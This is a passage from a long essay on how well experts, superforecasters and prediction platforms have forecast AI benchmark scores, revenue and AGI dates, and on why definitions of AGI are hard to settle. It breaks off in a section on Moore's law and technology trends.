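The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had an incentive to be accurate and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and 38 of the 172 had answers by mid-2025.

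On four AI questions, this is how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models raise the scores on all four tests together, so someone who underestimated language models would get every row of the table wrong. That makes the table closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but these figures would be right only if the outcomes were independent. The same problem affects any record built on AI tests, because twenty settled questions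 may provide only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

The participants expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A forecaster who learned to expect faster progress everywhere would have done worse on these questions.

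Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods across the 38 questions, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend.

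### LEAP's forecasts since 2025

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Three sets of LEAP forecasts can already be compared with actual results.

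| Test and deadline | Median expert | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% by the deadline |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

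FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The LEAP panel forecast scores on its three easier tiers, where the best score in April 2025 was 19%. The result for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the later one comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel.

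The experts' error was modest over the first few months. The result at the end of 2025 was just below their median 75th percentile of 41.3%, which put it inside the range they thought most likely. Their longer forecasts were badly wrong. The typical expert gave AI only a one in four chance of scoring above 93% by the end of 2030, and it passed that level more than four years before then.

A straight-line extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts' forecast, but still much too low. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 77% at the end of 2027, well above the 55% the experts forecast. But it would have been only about 50% in September 2026, when the actual score was 94%.

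The third forecast concerns the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

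### One coding test, three different scores

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on problems from programming competitions, and its makers keep adding new problems so that systems cannot have seen the answers in training. Published scores vary widely. When the test was new, *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model scored 53% on medium problems and 0% on hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after LEAP's survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

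LEAP asked only about hard problems, and GPT-5.2's score was for the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment below the institute's article, there were 15 of these and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

Todd does not say which problems his 53% refers to. It could be a score on hard problems from another quarter, or by another system on the same set, since eight out of 15 is 53%. It also matches the original score on medium problems, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. The safest figure for judging LEAP's forecast is 33%, because the institute says its question will resolve at that level or higher.

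Even that figure rests on only 15 problems, so solving one more adds almost seven percentage points. If GPT-5.2's true success rate on such problems were one in three, luck alone would move its score by about 12 points either way. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky result can raise the recorded score but an unlucky one cannot lower it. Still, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and expected the equivalent of about two problems out of 15 at the end of 2026.

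### Tests that change after the forecast

A test used for forecasting can change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The experts had forecast scores on the old version. If some of the old answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored 100% on that version, and part of the jump from 41% to 94% may come from more accurate marking.

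The dispute over MATH was about whether systems could use calculators. In August 2023, a system scored 84.3% by writing and running short programs, and a reader asked Steinhardt whether that counted. Someone who had helped collect human scores on the test said it did not, because many of the problems become easy if a computer can try a thousand possible answers. Another method would have added about ten points to the June 2023 score, but Steinhardt's rules excluded it because it used training data they did not allow.

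ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims that the best systems match superforecasters, but not that they beat them. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from a single exercise in 2024, so current AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human results. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Until then, the verdict on a forecast that AI would match superforecasters by 2026 depends on whether the 2024 human scores are an adequate benchmark.

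Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it depends on is discontinued. In a survey at the start of 2025, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for AI persuasion from medium to high. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories.

### Whether forecasters learned from their mistakes

Clear definitions did not prevent large errors. Marking differences that shift a test score by ten or fifteen points cannot explain the gap between a forecast of 12.7% and a result of 50.3%, and nobody disputes what an IMO gold medal is. The forecasters understood the questions, but most still underestimated the results. This is a serious problem for the view that narrow milestones are easy to forecast accurately.

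A defender of that view can reply that the mistakes came to light within a year or two, so the forecasters could correct them, whereas someone with a mistaken theory of the singularity might hold it for a whole career. The mistakes did come to light quickly, but that helps only if forecasters then improve, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

Steinhardt is the best example. He saw the first year's results, wrote down his reasoning and made two good forecasts. He admits that two is a small number, and he credits his ranges to practice at calibration. In the 2022 tournament, at least one participant quoted his results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, and they raised their forecasts after Minerva's result. Even so, their final forecasts gave what happened only a 9.3% chance.

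Feedback to the field seems to have helped less. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results showing that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests. Two months later, the LEAP panel began forecasting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, and its forecasts were too low. The time-horizon forecasts of the following spring were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The panellists could have read the institute's results, but not all of them had taken part in the 2022 tournament, so this does not show that individuals failed to learn from their own errors.

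Other people who followed AI closely had similar trouble. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its writer made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction about time horizons was already clearly too low.

A survey of 421 people run by the website AI Digest gives more encouragement. At the start of 2025, they predicted the best scores on five tests at the end of that year, and Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

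| Test | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The forecasts were a little less bold than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% at about the time of the survey. The forecasters only had to look one year ahead. They were also an unusual group, since most had some experience in AI and half expected HLMI by 2030. People who expect fast progress will look skilful in a year of fast progress, even if they are not skilled at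 forecasting.

Todd describes two mistakes in his forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, because the faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, when on a logarithmic scale the comparable rise is from 10% to 20%. He believes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, but his main forecast of that kind, a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, was still open when he wrote.

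A proper test would track the same people over several rounds of similar questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that LEAP's repeated surveys could show which experts respond well to new evidence and which change their minds at random. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the AI Digest survey, which will allow a second comparison when the year ends.

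Getting better at forecasting test results may not help much with the larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. These records therefore don't yet show whose date for general AI to trust.

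### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In the 2022 tournament, technical background gave forecasters a modest advantage on AI. Experts assigned, on average, two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did to the outcomes that occurred on the four AI questions. Over all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

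Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing news early. Steinhardt suggests they could have heard about Minerva's MATH score in time, since it came out close to the first deadline. One tournament participant wrote that he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. Such knowledge is useful for forecasting a year ahead but soon goes out of date.

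A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. In LEAP, the public's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2030 was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%. To check whether careless answers could explain this difference, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress, so general forecasting skill does not seem to explain the difference between the public and the experts.

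Specialised training in AI does not seem to explain it either. Within the panel, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. An economist who follows AI closely may therefore forecast test scores about as well as someone who builds the systems. (Murphy and colleagues compared what the groups predicted, not how accurate they turned out to be.)

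In Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster would have done well by taking what the leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it to take six to 18 months. His ranking of superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits LEAP, where their forecasts nearly matched those of experts on FrontierMath and were slightly higher on time horizons.

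His verdict on company leaders should be treated with more caution, because they rarely state probabilities and he had to judge informal remarks with no agreed rule for what counted. Leaders also know about systems that nobody else has seen, can decide which tests their staff will work on, and can raise money more easily by making bold predictions. Their remarks about the next model may be well informed, but that does not make the leaders reliable on the future of the economy. Murphy and colleagues note that some leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, a prediction most of the panel rejected.

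### Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast AI's effects on the world less accurately than they forecast test scores, as we would expect if test scores are easier to forecast. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI and which Epoch AI corrects to about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

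Revenue forecasts for 2026 were again too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue depends on many people's decisions, but companies record it in their accounts, so these errors were as easy to find as the errors about tests.

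The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on AI's effects than on test scores, which would explain why their errors went in both directions.

Poor data also makes forecasts of AI adoption hard to score. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours in late 2024. The economists who made that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. Much of the apparent growth could be measurement error, because 5.7% is within the revised range for late 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence of another underestimate.

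The groups disagreed more about driverless cars than about mathematics. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster and 12% for the median member of the public. Those who gave low forecasts cited snow, city regulations, vehicle costs and resistance from drivers, none of which affects a score on FrontierMath. The superforecasters were too cautious about AI tests, but their caution about driverless cars may still prove justified.

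Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment. They deserve some credit for not assuming that high test scores would quickly transform the economy, although predicting no change requires no knowledge of AI.

Some LEAP questions about employment will have clear numerical answers that still provide little evidence about AI. In late 2025, people with no more than a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the low figure, while others blamed the wider economy. If the share stays at 7%, both groups will have forecast accurately and could still disagree about the cause.

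## Why forecasts of general AI are hard to settle

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are the best-known attempts to turn AGI into a checkable event. Each replaces the idea of general intelligence with a list of tests. Close to two thousand people have forecast on each question, and people often cite the results in debates as the date by which forecasters expect AGI.

### Metaculus's weaker question

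Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, wrote the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, in January 2020. It originally defined AGI as a single system that meets four criteria, each easy for a typical college-educated person to meet. Metaculus now uses almost the same tests to define "weakly general AI". By changing the name, Metaculus seems to be admitting that a system could pass them all and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI.

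The first criterion is to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. No program ever won that medal, and the contest has not run since 2019. A separate Metaculus question on when the organisers would award the medal closed in March 2025 with the result "ambiguous". In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Metaculus's administrators have a harder test in mind, with informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four criteria. A judge could also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something it refuses to do. A developer would probably have to build a system specifically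 to impersonate people, and few companies want to sell one.

Current systems would probably meet the next two criteria. One is a score of 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a test of this kind, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, and developers have since largely switched to harder tests. The other is to match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that required a score of 600, and GPT-4 got 700. The original rule also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely publish what their training data contain, so outsiders could not have checked this, and Metaculus has dropped the requirement.

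The last criterion is to learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. No developer appears to have published an attempt with a general-purpose model under this rule. In June 2026 one of Anthropic's models finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. But players can stop and think before each move in that game, and *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

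One system has to do all this, and it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria would settle the question, so "weakly general AI" could count as achieved even if no system has played the game. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

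### The stronger question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets four harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who try to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

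Leading models already average above 90% on MMLU, but the minimum score for each subject may be impossible to reach by answering correctly. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 study, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, and a correct answer loses marks whenever the answer key is wrong. The programming set is also out of date, and developers now report results on newer tests.

The robot requirement is the main obstacle to meeting this definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so the definition could be harder to meet than automating remote office work. The review also considers the definition too easy in other ways, because it doesn't require a system to work independently on long projects or have new scientific ideas. An AI system could therefore fail to qualify even if it could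 do most remote jobs, and it could also qualify without being able to do them.

Forecasters seem to expect the robot requirement to delay general AI. In October 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the median for general AI. By late October 2026 the median forecast on another Metaculus question was that the first *superintelligent* AI would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to that month's median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, about ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. But if the forecasts are roughly consistent, some forecasters expect an AI more intelligent than any human before a robot that can build the car.

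### How the dates moved

Saved copies of the two questions, including one kept by Longterm Wiki, give these medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

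Over the whole period, the forecast date for general AI moved 20 months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved more than four months later. It would be odd for forecasters to become more optimistic about the harder event and more pessimistic about the easier one.

Part of the explanation is that a forecast should move later as time passes without the event happening. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Linear interpolation gives a chance of about 41% by late October 2026. A forecaster who learned only that no system had qualified by then would rule out that 41% and split the remaining 59% in half, which moves the median to late 2029. The same calculation for general AI moves its median to about the end of 2034. The actual October 2026 forecasts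 are both earlier than these dates, by two years for weakly general AI and four years for general AI.

The calculation assumes that the event has not happened if the question is still open, and many forecasters may not accept that. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 23 September 2026, a date already past. Some of those forecasts may have been old, but forecasting a past date can make sense because the official date is when somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges recognise it much later. For anyone who thinks such a system may already exist, another year without a ruling is only weak evidence against it, so the median should drift less.

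The wording affects some forecasts. On the prediction market Manifold, one trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". Between July and October 2026, the two medians moved earlier by about 12 and 23 months, but the rules do not seem to have changed, so the movement probably reflects beliefs about AI and the views of forecasters who had joined. However capable AI systems become, the date for weakly general AI still depends on somebody running the remaining tests or asking for a ruling.

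### Other forecasters, other targets

The LEAP panel defines AGI by the work it can do. The system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system kept in its developer's laboratory does not count, however capable it is.

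In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree this century, but there is a one-in-five chance that it won't. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different questions. Letting the panel vote guarantees an answer, but it also means that panellists are forecasting one another's opinions. They may also have had different standards in mind, because a footnote to the institute's article describes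 AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) doesn't define AGI. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the report every autumn and grades the previous year's predictions, which few forecasters do. He has counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

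Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sorted the nine predictions by how easily public information could settle them. He rated four as easy, including one that Visa or Mastercard will adopt a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. He rated only "AGI 2027" as impossible to settle. He allowed that it may be a flourish for the report's tenth year, and that leaving AGI undefined could be honest, since the date depends largely on the definition chosen.

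Past grades suggest that Benaich will have a lot of freedom in deciding whether a prediction came true. He gave a hit to the prediction that a song made with AI would reach the American top ten or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, partly because one had reached number 27 in Germany. He also gave a hit to the prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the best score of 90.88%, though the model reached only 89.53%. An undefined term leaves even more room for interpretation than these numerical targets did.

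The heads of AI laboratories tend to give early dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that he expected AGI in two to three years. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that earlier in the year he had said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system could have ordinary human abilities and still fail, since almost everyone who has ever lived would fail. The test would also be hard to run, because there is far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

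Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts a more modest achievement. His "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can, but does not match exceptional people. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg and Hassabis therefore name nearly the same years for different achievements, and a reader who sees only the dates would think they agreed.

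| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Legg | AI does what people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus forecasters | One system passes four tests, including the model car | November 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
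| LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Legg, Hassabis and Metaculus are forecasting different things, which could easily explain the few years between their dates. Such differences explain much less of the twenty years between Metaculus and the LEAP experts. If Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligent AI around 2030, they presumably expect a system that beats good professionals at office work by then or soon after, even allowing some years for it to become affordable. The LEAP experts expect that system two decades later, so most of the gap must come from a real disagreement about AI.

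Forecasts that use the same definition can also differ widely. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the tests from Metaculus's stronger question, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave the same chance by March 2028. Four years of progress account for some of the difference, but 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people unusually excited about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. To separate such disagreements from differences in definition, FutureSearch has compared forecasts by researchers who were all predicting roughly the same thing, the automation of most purely cognitive labour.

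### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 a dispute broke out over a system that already existed, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. The dispute followed the release of its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March, the best AI system scored 0.5%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

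The scores differ because Astra was tested with two different *harnesses*, the programs that pass a model each new screen, store what it has done and send its moves back to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing its memory of earlier steps. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models.

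Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. Someone comparing models should hold the surrounding software, or harness, fixed, while someone who wants to know what OpenAI's technology can do has no reason to remove its memory features. A forecast that "an AI system will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would be true with one harness and, so far, false with the other. The forecaster could have prevented this by naming the harness, but few people would have thought to do so before seeing the two scores differ by 37 points.

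Naming the harness would not have settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that, even with a score of 99.9%. This fits the standard it set in late 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a low score on one such test can rule AGI out, but no score can establish it, because somebody may later invent another test. The standard is reasonable, but forecasters cannot use it to identify the date AGI arrives.

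### Passing the test without the event

A test that stands in for a harder-to-judge event is a *proxy*. Let *M* mean that a system has passed the proxy by some date, and *E* that the event people care about has happened. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*M*) × *P*(*E* | *M*) + *P*(not *M*) × *P*(*E* | not *M*)

A forecasting platform estimates only *P*(*M*), the probability that a system passes the test. Suppose it is 80%. A forecaster who gives the event a 50% chance of having happened if a system has passed, and a 10% chance if none has, would put *P*(*E*) at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. Another who agrees on the 10% but replaces the 50% with 90% would get 74%. The two could agree about every test result and still be 32 points apart on the event, which is what matters to them, because they disagree about what a pass implies. A better forecast of the test would not resolve that disagreement.

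Passing a test can also become weaker evidence of general ability over time. In 2020 it was reasonable to think that a program that could pass the SAT and Winograd tests would be good at many other things, but once developers know which tests people are watching, they can train for them. The outcome of a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the system that settles the stronger question AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that the criteria would turn out too weak. With only a handful of traders, the market means little as a forecast, but it illustrates the problem because it compares a precise question with one person's judgement.

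Definitions based on work have a similar weakness. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere points out that technology often replaces a job with something different. Portable music players, for example, did not automate concert halls, and a restaurant owner might redesign the menu around what machines can cook. Someone in 2040 who asks whether AI outperforms a profession as it was practised in 2025 may find that hardly anyone still works that way.

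### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a better test is misguided. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will bring sudden large effects, so a company's announcement of AGI gives firms and governments nothing definite to act on. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate strategic consequences. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as firms find uses for it, reorganise their work and deal with its failures. A definition based on capability therefore can't be used to predict when the effects will come, and one based on effects can only be applied afterwards. Some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model AGI when it was released in April 2025, but no sudden large effects followed.

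Metaculus forecasts give their argument some support. The median forecast is that 39.7% of working-age Americans will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. The middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7%, which would be a social upheaval, to 55.6%, which might look like a bad recession. Only 28 people answered, but they evidently did not think that knowing the date of AGI would help them much in predicting what came next.

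The argument depends heavily on slow adoption, which is more plausible for hospitals and courts than for AI systems that do AI research, because a laboratory can use its own systems as soon as they are ready. Estimating a date can also be useful when a change is gradual. A government in 1800 would have benefited from knowing whether to expect industrialisation in 20 years or 100, even though nobody can name the day on which a country became industrialised.

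One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to replace the single line with several levels. Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this in *Levels of AGI* in 2023, with grades for matching the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. LEAP has tried a scale for effects, asking panellists how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10. Someone still has to decide which level AI has reached, but a difference of one level is a much smaller disagreement than yes versus no. The scale also shows changes of opinion that a forecast date would not show. The average forecast of superforecasters who answered twice rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months.

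Another reply is to ask about several proxies at once. Sempere recommends *Future Indices*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which combines overlapping questions into an index. Each question may miss part of the idea, but they are unlikely to all miss the same part. An index might include whether a robot can assemble a model car, the share of remote jobs that AI can do, and how much research it does unaided, so passing one easy test would barely change the result. Sempere admits that such questions take a lot of work to write and are dull to answer, and that an idea like "disempowering humanity" would still be ambiguous. Someone also has to decide how much each question counts, and two people who weight robotics differently could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

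The philosopher Toby Ord defends forecasting the arrival of AGI even though the event is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud, which looks distinct from far away but loses its edges up close. He wants to know how long people have to prepare for AI, so he forecasts when it will be capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress.

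A critic replied that these examples differ greatly and are themselves vague, and that people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would have to work out how hard the last 1% are. A few of those jobs may stay with people for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger that worries him. He would then also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for preparing.

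Ord's choice makes sense for someone planning a career or a research programme, who needs a rough range of dates and can tolerate some vagueness. But if he says 2035 and someone else says 2028, they may never agree on who was closer. Sempere adds that some of these outcomes would make settling the forecast pointless. Nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction, and winnings would be of little use if everyone became unimaginably wealthy.

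## Extrapolating hardware, benchmark and task-length trends

A forecaster without a good definition of general AI can still measure something related to it, such as the price of computing or AI test scores, and extend the trend. This method would have given useful estimates of when computers would beat the best human chess players. For a broad transition such as the singularity, its value depends on how long the trend continues and whether anyone knows what level the measure must reach.

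### How reliable technology trends have been

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted this would continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law held for more than fifty years. That is a little generous, because Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. Growth stayed exponential, but a forecaster who kept the original rate would soon have been badly wrong, since over ten years doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

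Moore's law may also be famous only because it happened to last. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested similar rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data available up to a past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. One rule was a general version of Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles.

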